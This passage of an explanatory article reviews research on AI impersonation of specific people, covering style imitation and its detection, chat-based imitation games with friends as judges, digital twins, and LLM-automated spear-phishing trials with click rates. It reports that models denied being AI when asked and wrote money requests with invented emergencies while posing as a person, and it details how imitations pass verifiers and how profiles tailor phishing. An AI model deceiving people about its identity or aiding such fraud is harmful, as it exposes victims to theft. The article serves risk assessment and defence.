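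People naturally repeat their favourite phrases, so Gupta and Ishihara compared each author's first three reviews with the other three, and found 58 exact matches across all 100 authors. Gemini had more than ten times as many. The other models repeated less than the authors did, which suggests they had missed the favourite phrases that make a person recognisable.

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini succeeded largely by reusing text from the samples. Part of their evidence is that its imitations came closer to an author's style when they shared more words with the samples, which was not true of any of the other models. That is a correlation, and Gemini may also have had some real skill at imitation. The difference hardly matters to an impersonator, because a copied sentence has the victim's spelling and rhythm even if the model has learned nothing about their style.

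This is a reason to store a description of someone's style rather than verbatim messages. A thief can reuse Dilys's text to Owen word for word, but would have to write their own message from a note like "ends with one x". A full message archive would be worse, because it probably includes something she wrote on almost any routine subject.

Real messages don't always produce a better imitation than a description of the writer's style, though. Sawant tested a model with five of a blogger's posts, and then with only a written profile of the blogger's style, drawn from up to ten posts. On a scale where higher means more alike, the posts produced a similarity of 0.508 and the profile 0.502, a difference well within the margin of error. With no information about the blogger, the model scored 0.484. Two random human bloggers scored 0.626. So when the model was trying to write in someone's style,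 a description helped about as much as samples did, and neither helped much.

More samples don't seem to help a prompted model either. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of examples from two to ten, and the results barely changed. An agent that deletes all but 100 of its 10,000 verbatim messages has therefore probably done little to hinder this kind of imitation, since 2,100 words is only about 210 texts of ten words each.

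A large archive matters more for fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on one person's writing. The best evidence comes from literary authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared imitations of well-known writers by graduates of creative-writing programmes and by AI models. Readers with the same literary training clearly preferred the human imitations when the models had only instructions and a few examples, but preferred the AI's when the models had been fine-tuned on an author's works. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning used about 583 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as prompting did.

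Few people have written several novels, but someone who sends 40 ten-word messages a day writes about 146,000 words a year. A searchable archive of those messages could therefore hold enough text for fine-tuning within a few years, though the ten entries in Dilys's agent memory are too little text. A method that works on literary prose may not work as well on everyday text messages.

### Why other experiments gave different answers

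Zeng and Nini also found that prompted imitation fails. They had GPT-4o rewrite a stranger's text in the style of a target author, using emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and tweets. Their instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans, voted on the best one, wrote five versions and voted again. They tested the results with six verification methods, three built on neural networks and three on simpler statistics.

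The outcome measure was a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the same author, negative if it favours different authors, and near zero if it is inconclusive. The great majority of results were negative. Elaborate instructions had no consistent advantage over the single-sentence instruction. Two of the neural methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people.

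That last result is odd, since a deliberate imitation ought to be harder to reject than a text by someone who isn't trying to imitate the author. Zeng and Nini attribute it to GPT-4o's writing being too varied. People reuse the same words and constructions, and the model repeated itself less than any of the human groups did. This fits what Gupta and Ishihara found about pet phrases. Zeng and Nini suspect that the neural methods were partly detecting AI writing in general, rather than the absence of one person's style.

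In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) reported a much more alarming success rate of up to 78%. They rewrote stories by hundreds of people to pass as the work of five other, prolific fan fiction writers. One method retrieved the target's writing, extracted its style and applied it to the new text with Mistral, a small open model. The other fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019.

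These attacks involved more steps than a plain request, but the models were much weaker than GPT-4o, so model ability can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from how the two teams reported their results. The 78% is the highest figure for a single author, and the averages were 50% for Mistral and 55% for a larger version of it. Zeng and Nini reported the average strength of the evidence, which can be negative even if some imitations pass.

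The choice of verifier probably matters too. Alperin and colleagues attacked one neural verifier and set its threshold low, at 0.29, to balance its two kinds of error. Fewer imitations would have passed at a threshold of 0.5. Zeng and Nini used six verifiers, and one, AdHominem, gave many imitations nearly inconclusive scores. An attacker tested only against AdHominem would look far more successful. Neither team tried the other's attack, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

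Wang and colleagues show most clearly how much a study's set-up can change its results. They tested six models on more than 400 ordinary writers, usually with five samples of each person's writing. About 96% of the imitated emails passed verification, while Zeng and Nini's imitations mostly failed, even though both studies used emails from Enron.

The difference comes largely from the content. Wang and colleagues gave the model a summary of a real email, asked it to write that email in the author's style, and compared the result with the original, so both texts were about the same thing. About 85% still passed when the model had no samples of the author's writing, so the samples can account for only about the last 11 percentage points. Zeng and Nini started from a stranger's text, so shared content did not help the imitation. For the statistical methods, they also replaced nouns, verbs and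 other words that reveal the topic.

Wang and colleagues' pass rates were lower for less formal writing, at between 50% and 66% on Reddit and about 20% on blogs. Zeng and Nini's verifiers likewise had the lowest confidence on emails and the highest on tweets. If the pattern holds for private messages, Dilys's mail to a supplier would be easier to fake than her texts to Owen, because it contains less of her personal style.

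### What a human reader would notice

None of these experiments measured whether anyone would act on a forged message. Gupta and Ishihara say that an imitation can fail verification and still deceive its recipient, and Zeng and Nini make the same point about their own work, which had no human judges. Starbuck's emails, for example, failed a detailed linguistic analysis, but only after some of the people who knew his wife had believed them.

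Verification software also judges a message by different features than a brother would. Before their tests, Zeng and Nini removed signatures and routine greetings from the emails, and emojis from the texts and tweets, which is sensible if the aim is to measure deeper habits. But a greeting or sign-off may be the first thing Owen checks, and it is the easiest to copy. Using the sign-off from entry 2 in Dilys's agent memory ("ends with one 'x'") wouldn't change the score in such a test, but it might do a lot to reassure Owen.

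People can be poor judges even of their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows or an apology, until they sounded right. Software still placed the edited versions closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote unaided, but the participants considered them as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. If writers don't notice the difference, a relative reading in a hurry may not either.

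Readers can also learn to suspect AI writing without knowing the supposed author. This protection is weaker if the impersonator asks the model for more human-sounding text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), people's accuracy at telling AI texts from human ones fell from 87.6% to 72.5% when the researchers told the models to write more like people.

A text that satisfies the software may also look wrong to a human. In one example from Alperin and colleagues' GPT-2 method, a character is "expecting a little more" twice in the same sentence. A verifier that scores style may not detect the repetition, but Owen would find it strange in a message from his sister. He also knows things about her that no measure of style includes, though how well friends and family use such knowledge in conversation is a separate question.

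The results are also limited by the age of the models tested. Gupta and Ishihara ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and GPT-4o was already an old model when Zeng and Nini published in March 2026. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released stronger models since, and these may not fail as the older ones did. But greater general ability doesn't guarantee better imitation. GPT 5.2 Pro passed no more often than the cheaper GPT 5.2, and both did worse than Gemini, which passed by a simpler method.

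### Verification as a defence

The same software could in principle protect Owen if his mail program compared each new message from Dilys with her earlier ones and warned him when the style didn't match. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025), a simple comparison of style picked a real continuation of a text over GPT-4o's 82% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy ranged from 55% on academic writing to 100% on podcast transcripts. Casual language may therefore suit this defence, as it did in the experiments with tweets and blogs.

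However, Abbas used 500-word passages, and Dilys's text to Owen has ten words. Alperin and colleagues cut their stories to about 250 tokens because earlier research had found this to be the minimum for a proper test. Zeng and Nini joined many texts or tweets into one long sample. A check of this kind might catch an impersonator who had been writing to Owen for a week, but it would have very little text to analyse in the first message, which may be the one that asks for money.

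False alarms are another problem. The verifiers that Wang and colleagues trained were right about 88% to 91% of the time on human writing. If a mail program wrongly rejected one genuine message in ten, someone who received 1,000 messages a year from his sister would get about 100 false warnings, and he would soon stop reading them. Requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning would reduce the number of false alarms, but the program would miss more imitations.

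Personal agents make imitations harder to detect because they write messages for their users. If Dilys lets her agent draft a reply to Owen and changes a few words, the message is really from her, but its style is partly the agent's. Software that rejects messages because they read like AI would reject hers too. Jemama and Kumar (2025) conclude in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?* that matching someone's style and avoiding detection as AI are separable, so adding an AI detector wouldn't settle who sent the message.

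The check also needs a collection of Dilys's genuine messages for comparison, which is useful to a thief. Owen's phone already has one in his conversation with her. If the comparison ran there, neither her agent nor his would have to keep another copy.

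## Passing as a person in conversation with people who know them

Owen can also check whether a message is from Dilys by replying to it. An impersonator then has to keep up her style for several minutes, respond to whatever her brother brings up, and know what she would know. Three small studies have tested whether language models can do this for a particular person. They used that person's private messages and, unlike the software tests of style, relied on judges who knew the person.

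### Three-minute chats with friends and relatives

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three studies, with 12 people to imitate and 114 judges who knew them. A judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model posing as that person. The judge then rated the other party from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and learned the answer before the next chat. The researchers matched each model's typing speed to the imitated person's and added random pauses, so that speed wouldn't reveal the model.

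GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each imitated a person using instructions and a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500, 4,000 or all of a person's usable examples (13,000 on average). Each example was one reply by that person and the conversation before it. Most of the imitations also had a memory, which condensed years of messages into events and broader patterns and gave the model up to seven relevant items during a chat.

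Each chat started from one of 120 topics. Some, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested style, while others, such as a favourite holiday, called for personal knowledge. The last two columns give the average rating for each group of topics.

| Who was typing | Training examples | Memory | Judged to be the real person | Style topics | Personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Yes | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
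| o1 | None | Yes | 13% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | Yes | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama | 500 | Yes | 25% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama | 4,000 | Yes | 35% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama | Full history | No | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama | Full history | Simple search only | 41% | 2.97 | 3.94 |
| Llama | Full history | Yes | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | – | – | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Even the real people passed only 71% of the time with judges who were their friends or relatives. If a judge met the best imitation in half of the chats and the real person in the other half, the judge would be right about 63% of the time at these rates, compared with 50% for guessing.

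A small model with the right training data did better than much larger models without it, and fine-tuning it cost less than $5 in computing. GPT-4o and o1 wrote polished, professional replies. Claude picked up abbreviations and emojis, but its replies were too enthusiastic, and one judge rejected it for that reason. These models all date from 2024, so the results, especially for prompting, may understate what an impersonator could do now.

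### What training adds and what memory adds

Among the fine-tuned models with the full memory system, which include those trained on 500 and 4,000 examples, the pass rates are 25%, 35% and 44%, so more training data does seem to help. The model that passed 42% of the time had no memory, so the four rates together don't show the effect of adding more data and then memory.

The effect of memory can be seen only among the models trained on the full history. Memory raised their pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.7 points, so the study detected no effect on whether an imitation passed. The ratings may show a trade-off. With memory, the rating on personal topics rose from 3.50 to 4.17 (a gain of 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.40), while the rating on style topics fell from 3.48 to 3.19 (a loss of 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.32). Neither change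 is clearly different from zero, though Shi and colleagues noticed that models sometimes forced a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong.

The scores only partly support the idea that training supplies the voice and memory supplies the facts. Among the fine-tuned models with full memory, the style rating changed little as training data increased (3.08, 2.81, 3.19), while the rating on personal topics rose from 2.53 to 4.11 between 500 and 4,000 examples. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of training before it can use a memory naturally. Judges who hear the right voice may also become less critical of the facts. Shi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of topic overlap, since a judge can bring up personal matters while discussing pizza.

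In one chat, an imitation without memory told a friend of the person it was imitating that its first expensive purchase had been a 4K camera and that it used to take pictures of friends. The friend didn't remember the person being interested in photography and gave that as a reason for doubt, but still gave a rating of 6 out of 7. Friends don't know everything about each other, so an invented fact may pass as something they hadn't heard before.

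### Acquaintances and strangers as judges

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, found clearer signs that training and memory do different jobs. They worked with one volunteer's archive of 72,652 messages, covering about ten years of private chats. Their test had no live conversation. Judges saw a question, the volunteer's real answer and answers from five versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. Half of the 60 questions were everyday chat and half asked for opinions. The main measure was the selection rate:

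SR(m) = C(m) / C(total)

Here C(m) is the number of times judges ranked source m first, and C(total) is the total number of first-place rankings across all sources, including the volunteer. If judges ranked six answers at random, each source would have a selection rate of about 17%.

Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers, who received a short profile covering work, education and demographics. The strangers often preferred an imitation to the real answer, and they preferred a version with memory but no fine-tuning to the volunteer's own words (p < 0.0000001). The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation, and preferred it to the best imitation (p = 0.006).

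Those p-values are less reliable than they look, because the tests treat each ranking as separate even though the same 12 people produced all of them. Another seven friends might have judged differently. The difference between friends and strangers is still plausible, because a stranger can only judge whether an answer sounds human. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes a similar failure among people who worked by text with teammates they didn't know. They labelled AI teammates as human 358 times and as AI 217 times, and overall they did no better than guessing.

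Among the volunteer's friends, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, retrieval and memory helped most with opinions, and combining them worked best. When asked about films, the version with only fine-tuning gave a short, casual reply about mysteries and science fiction. The version with only retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like an individual, and a combined version briefly mentioned *Interstellar*. All three answers are believable, and only someone who knew the volunteer could tell which was right.

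In Shi and colleagues' study, judges were better at spotting imitations if they often texted the imitated person or had more experience of AI. Friends and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person. Owen has read thousands of messages from his sister Dilys, so he would probably be hard to fool. Their mother would be easier to fool if she and Dilys mostly talk on the phone.

### The Personal Imitation Game

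In Wellyanto and colleagues' game, a judge chats with the target and an impersonator in the same room for up to ten minutes, then has to pick the real target.

Ten groups of three people who knew each other well first played the game without AI. The judge picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, about what guessing would achieve. In the other 13, the human impersonator succeeded using only their own knowledge of a friend. Judges were always right in two groups and always wrong in one, and these were the three closest groups. Close friendship can help the judge recognise the target, but it also helps the impersonator.

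The AI version imitated the paper's lead author. The archive held 434,085 messages from six platforms, about 39% of them sent by the author. For each reply, software retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, together with the results of a personality test, notes on the author's writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The team did not fine-tune the model. Each reply cost about four cents.

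The judges were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, who didn't know that any player was an AI. When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author, they chose it in 7 of 20 rounds.

Neither rate differs significantly from chance. If the judges had tossed a coin, a result at least as uneven as 7 of 10 would occur about 34% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 7 of 20 about 26% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 40% to 89% for the system's success against a friend and 18% to 57% against the author. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore don't claim that the system imitates the author better than a friend does, and the data don't show that it loses to the author either.

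The comparison between the two rates is even weaker. The contest with a friend always came first and the contest with the author last, so the judges had already read the system's messages before the contest with the author. The author also had to answer two chats at once, while each copy of the system had only one, which may have made him seem less attentive than usual. The study covers only one target, who also helped build the system and recruited the judges from his friends.

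At the end of the session, the researchers asked the judges whether any player might have been an AI, and 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Asking this invites suspicion, so fewer may have noticed during the game.

### What gave the imitations away

The judges who caught Wellyanto and colleagues' system mostly complained that it overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with the same greeting in the same format, and used one of his catchphrases early in a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. Most models in Gupta and Ishihara's test of product reviews did the opposite and left out the authors' favourite phrases. The difference may come from the notes on style, because a model given a list of someone's habits can easily use all of them in every message.

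The system was also too agreeable. One judge called the other player incompetent, got no reaction, and became suspicious because the author would have argued back. Wellyanto and colleagues suspect they contributed to this by telling the model to stay on topic.

The system made little use of what it knew. The real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and that helped the judge identify him. The system saw the same exchange but didn't respond to it. In another chat it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the judge wasn't sure the author had ever been to New York. So an archive of 434,085 messages doesn't help much if the software doesn't find the relevant one when it is needed. *CloneMem* (2026), a benchmark for imitations built from diaries, messages and emails, also found that existing memory systems had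 limited ability to follow a person's experiences and opinions over time.

Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject or reversed an opinion mid-chat, probably because real message histories are full of replies to events that the messages don't mention. Judges reliably exposed imitations by asking about something current, such as a recent Super Bowl half-time show, or about where the other person was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models answered no.

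Asking about the present is a good way for Owen to detect a thief who has only copied the memory of his sister's agent, since the copy gets older every day. It would work less well against someone who had taken over the agent, which can check her calendar and latest messages before answering. None of the three studies tested an imitation with such live access.

### How much of an archive an imitation needs

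In Shi and colleagues' data, ratings rose with the number of training examples, but each gain required several times as much data. If every message counts as one example, someone who sends 40 messages a day would produce 500 examples in about two weeks, 4,000 in a little over three months and 13,000 in about eleven months. A year of ordinary texting would be enough to build something like the study's best imitation.

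Llama trained on 500 examples performed about as well as Claude, which reached 25% with one sample chat. But the researchers gave all their models comparable access to personal information, so Llama presumably also drew on memories condensed from many more messages. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker needs only 500 messages to match Claude. Deleting most of someone's verbatim messages while keeping detailed summaries of them may still leave an impersonator with quite a lot to use.

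A longer message history improves an imitation only up to a point. Guo and colleagues added one year of messages at a time, starting with the most recent, and their imitation improved until it had about eight years. Beyond that the scores levelled off and then fell slightly, perhaps because old messages reflect how the volunteer used to write. Software scored the imitations by counting shared words and phrases, and no person judged them. *CARD* (2026) tests a method for personalising generated text. Its software scores on one task came close to their peak with about ten past texts, while on another task a long history made the results worse. Evidently, no single number of messages marks the point below which someone is safe.

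The kind of messages an attacker has may matter as much as the number. An early version that Wellyanto and colleagues built from the author's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, was polite and reserved. A version built only from his Tinder messages flirted aggressively. An attacker who wanted to deceive Owen would do better with a few hundred of Dilys's messages to her family than with thousands of her messages to the clinic's suppliers.

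A short description can also fix an error that a large archive doesn't. The author writes "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, and the model treated it as a typo until the notes on his style explained it. An agent might infer this kind of observation and store it as a single line.

### Predicting what someone would say

If the archive doesn't contain an answer to Owen's question, the model has to guess what Dilys would say. Research on digital twins, models meant to answer questions as a particular person would, gives an idea of how accurate such guesses are. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking and preferences. The twins and the people they modelled then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

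The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Twins that knew only 14 demographic facts, such as age, region and income, reached 0.145, so hundreds of personal answers added rather little. The twins were about 75% accurate, measured by how close each answer was to the human's on the answer scale, but random answers scored 63%. Accuracy was no higher with the full profile than with demographics alone.

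Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why accuracy can look good when a model knows hardly anything about the individual. They split each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's deviation from it

A model that predicts the average answer for everybody will often be nearly right. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, this prediction was more accurate than those of the language models. Dilys's deviations from the average would identify her. Using Peng and colleagues' data, Ahn and colleagues found that models explained 0.10% of the variation in people's deviations when given no personal information, 2.19% when given demographics and 4.44% when given the full profile.

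Some of that variation is unpredictable because people don't always give the same answer twice. When participants in a related dataset answered the same questions about four weeks apart, roughly 61% of the variation was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than other people do, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answer to the same question.

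That last comparison is the useful one for judging agent memory. A record of what someone has said about a subject is a good guide to what they think about it, whereas even a detailed profile is a poor guide to their views on a new subject. An agent that has stored Dilys's preference for an aisle seat can look it up, but nobody could work it out from her job, habits and personality.

Newer models have made little difference to this. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several, including DeepSeek V4-Flash. In its comparison across 17 tasks, most correlations between the models' answers and those of the individuals they imitated were below 0.30. When the models predicted personality, a selection of closely related facts worked nearly as well as all the available information about the person.

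These are survey answers, and a chat differs in ways that could help an impersonator. Owen doesn't know how his sister would answer most survey questions, so he wouldn't notice a wrong guess. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a test closer to conversation, based on social media posts, Telegram messages and characters from novels. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the person's actual reply from four options 76% of the time on average. When Claude had to write the reply itself, a second model picked that reply as the best match for the person only 48% of the time. The models were better at matching a person's word choice and opinions than at matching their tone or recalling details about them, which fits what the author's friends noticed in the Personal Imitation Game.

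### Alert judges and missing requests

The judges in Shi and colleagues' study knew that some of their partners were AI, and those in the Personal Imitation Game knew that one player was an impostor. People reading ordinary messages don't expect an AI or an impostor. Wellyanto and colleagues note that people normally assume others are who they say they are, so an imitation that passes in a game should pass more easily in everyday life. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though many now use AI to write them.

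A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Psychologists separate a judge's ability to tell two things apart from the judge's general readiness to say yes. They measure the ability as:

d′ = z(G) − z(I)

How well a judge tells genuine partners from imitations can be measured by d′ = z(G) − z(I). G is the share of genuine partners the judge accepts, I is the share of imitations the judge accepts, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell genuine partners from imitations. For the best imitation in Shi and colleagues' study, G was 0.705 and I was 0.444, which gives a d′ of about 0.68.

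Suppose Owen has the same ability but, like most people, accepts 99% of the genuine messages he gets from his sister. He would then accept about 95% of the imitations. He would accept about 87% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed only 25% of the time in the study. The calculation assumes that the normal curves fit and that Owen pays as much attention as a judge in an experiment, which he probably doesn't. It's an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how an imitation that seldom fools suspicious judges could still usually fool someone who isn't suspicious.

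Other features of the experiments make impersonation look easier than it would be in practice. The Personal Imitation Game barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what the judge had given the target for a birthday, because they would have ended the game at once. Owen can ask whatever he likes. He can also call his sister, and he would see if the message came from an unfamiliar number. The chat software in the experiments hid this kind of clue.

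None of the three studies asked a judge for money or a password, which is their biggest omission. Shi and colleagues showed that models would write requests for money while posing as a particular person, including with an invented emergency, but their experiment measured only whether judges believed the imitation. Someone who doesn't question a chat about pizza may become careful when it turns to a bank transfer. In the calculation above, the request could make Owen as suspicious as the judges were, and the share of imitations he accepted would fall from 95% back towards 44%.

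The closest experiment that included a request used strangers rather than imitations of a known person. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text with two strangers every day for a week. The volunteers were not told that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human, or roughly ten people and four.

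The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI partner, and many described it as attentive and a good listener. Nearly all of the few who became suspicious during the week decided it was human after all, even when it had forgotten a volunteer's name and said it was forgetful. However, the AI and human partners recommended different apps for different reasons, the human partners had only six hours of training, and the study required everyone to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. A stranger has to build trust over a week, whereas someone posing as Dilys would start with the trust Owen already has in his sister. No experiment has measured how often such existing trust would lead someone to send money when asked.

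## Phishing tailored with public information

Phishing experiments do include a request, though asking someone to open a link is asking for less than a bank transfer. Researchers have sent these emails to thousands of people, using only information that anyone can find online. The results give a baseline for the added risk, since they show how often a stranger with a search engine can already get someone like Dilys Harker to open a link.

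A search for Dilys's work address would probably turn up her job, the clinic's website and perhaps a talk at a veterinary conference. That is enough for an attacker to write a plausible invitation to a course on running a practice. The search wouldn't reveal the care-home fees or anything else that only her friends and family know. But the supposed sender is an outsider with a professional reason to write, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate Owen or Bea.

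The usual measure of phishing success is the click rate. Someone who clicks a link may still close the page instead of entering a password, so the number of people who lose anything is probably much smaller than the number who click.

### Students who had signed up for emails

For *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent one email to each of 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. The participants had signed up for a $5 reward and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers didn't tell them until afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the links recorded clicks.

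For the automated emails, software took each person's affiliation and field from the sign-up form, searched the web and wrote a profile, usually from two to five sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. The profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. An attacker without the sign-up form would probably make more mistakes.

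| Type of email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (the control) | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated, then checked by a person | 14 of 25 | 56% |

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found click rates of 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that followed an expert method.

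The rise from 12% to 54% can't be attributed to tailoring alone, because the emails differed in much more than that. The control was real spam about a research workshop that charged a fee, which the researchers had toned down until mail programs accepted it. The experts' email appeared to come from a respected researcher at a well-known university. It addressed the recipient by name, offered a place on a research project and mentioned a deadline. Many students would prefer the second offer even if neither sender knew anything about them.

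The experts' email is the more useful comparison. Everyone in that group got the same text apart from the name, and it worked because they were all students or researchers. Emails based on individual profiles did no better, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 28 percentage points in either direction.

A formatting mistake complicates the comparison further. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the rest of the text, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 people who got the email as intended, 5 clicked (38%). That difference could also be due to chance.

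About 40% of the people in the two automated groups who explained their reaction said that personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. So recipients noticed the tailoring, but this doesn't show that it changed what they did. Heiding and colleagues expect the same email sent to everyone to do worse with a more varied audience, which seems right. An offer of a research project wouldn't interest most of Dilys's colleagues, and automated tailoring would let an attacker find a separate pretext for each of them.

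### A test on 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the largest experiment and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026 as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators and technical staff, as part of the university's regular security training. Staff learned from a briefing a week earlier that they should expect test emails, but not the exact dates.

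The software started with only an email address. It searched for the address, read the first five results and summarised them in a profile. It then picked whichever of 12 invented senders seemed most likely to interest that person, and wrote the email. Most of the emails were conference invitations, offers of collaboration and similar academic mail. The researchers used small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, because they assumed an attacker would avoid commercial services that might detect the activity.

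Only 4,010 of the employees (52%) had public information linked to their address. A senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote by hand to 100 of them, picked at random, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The software wrote to another 3,310. The remaining 600, and everyone who had no public information, received one of two generic emails. One asked the recipient to change the password for the university's file-sharing service. The other, written by GPT-4o, invited the recipient to take a staff survey.

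| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Tailored, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for the automated emails, calculated from emails sent. They calculated their other three rates from emails delivered, and on that basis the automated rate is 10.4%. The correction makes little practical difference.

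Only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a survey afterwards, which is too few to rely on. Those who had received an automated tailored email mostly said they were curious and felt little pressure. If that is typical, the common advice to distrust urgent messages would have done little to protect them.

### Comparing people who have public profiles

The paper's main result is that tailoring multiplied the click rate by 2.74. All the tailored emails, including the hand-written ones, got 354 clicks from 3,276 delivered emails, and all the generic ones got 144 from 3,653. Without the hand-written emails, the ratio is 2.6. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the lead author's institute, gives 2.4, which is 10.0% divided by 4.1%.

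All three ratios could overstate the effect of tailoring, because everyone who got a tailored email had a public profile, while 85% of those who got a generic one did not. People with profiles may be more likely to click on any email.

People with profiles do seem to click more readily. The paper's appendix gives results for the 600 who were sent generic emails. Of the 547 whose email arrived, 32 clicked (5.9%), compared with 112 of 3,106 people without a profile (3.6%). More emails to people without a profile failed to arrive, so that group may also include more working addresses that nobody reads, which could explain the difference.

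The fairer comparison uses only people with profiles:

tailored: 330 / 3,177 = 10.4%

generic: 32 / 547 = 5.9%

ratio: 10.4 / 5.9 ≈ 1.8

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is wide, from about 1.25 to 2.5, because the generic group had only 32 clicks. Tailoring still works, but it produced about 4.5 extra clicks per 100 emails, compared with the more than six implied by the headline groups.

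The result also depends on which generic email is used for comparison. The click rate for automated tailoring was 2.1 times that of the password request (14 clicks from 283 people with profiles) but only 1.5 times that of the staff survey (18 from 264). The confidence interval for the second ratio just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The survey may be the better comparison, since a language model wrote it too and staff were used to password requests from earlier training. In 2024, two generic test emails at the same university had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. A well-chosen generic email can evidently get a fair share of the clicks that tailoring does, as the experts' email did in Heiding and colleagues' study.

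The hand-written emails did much better, at 24% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 34%). The person who wrote them had the same kind of public information as the software and spent only seven minutes on each. The automated emails therefore probably did worse because of how the models used the information, rather than how much of it they had. One person wrote all 100 hand-written emails, so another expert might have done better or worse.

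Stronger models would probably close some of that gap. In a small trial by Czybik and colleagues, ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models did, and the models available now are far more capable than those in either experiment. For an attacker today, 24% therefore seems a more realistic baseline than 10%, at least among staff who have had training and a warning. Heiding and colleagues' 54% is harder to apply elsewhere because their participants had signed up to receive emails.

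### Why people with the longest profiles clicked least

A tailored email might work better the more an attacker can find out about the target. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length, in tokens, of the profile the software wrote about them. The generic column in this table combines the two generic emails.

| Length of profile | Clicked tailored email | Clicked generic email | Ratio |
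|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium (477 to 656) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long (over 656) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

The drop in the last row of the tailored column is far too large to be due to chance. The ratios are much less certain, because each of the two generic emails got only three to seven clicks per group. For people with long profiles, the ratio's confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.2, so the experiment detected no benefit from tailoring.

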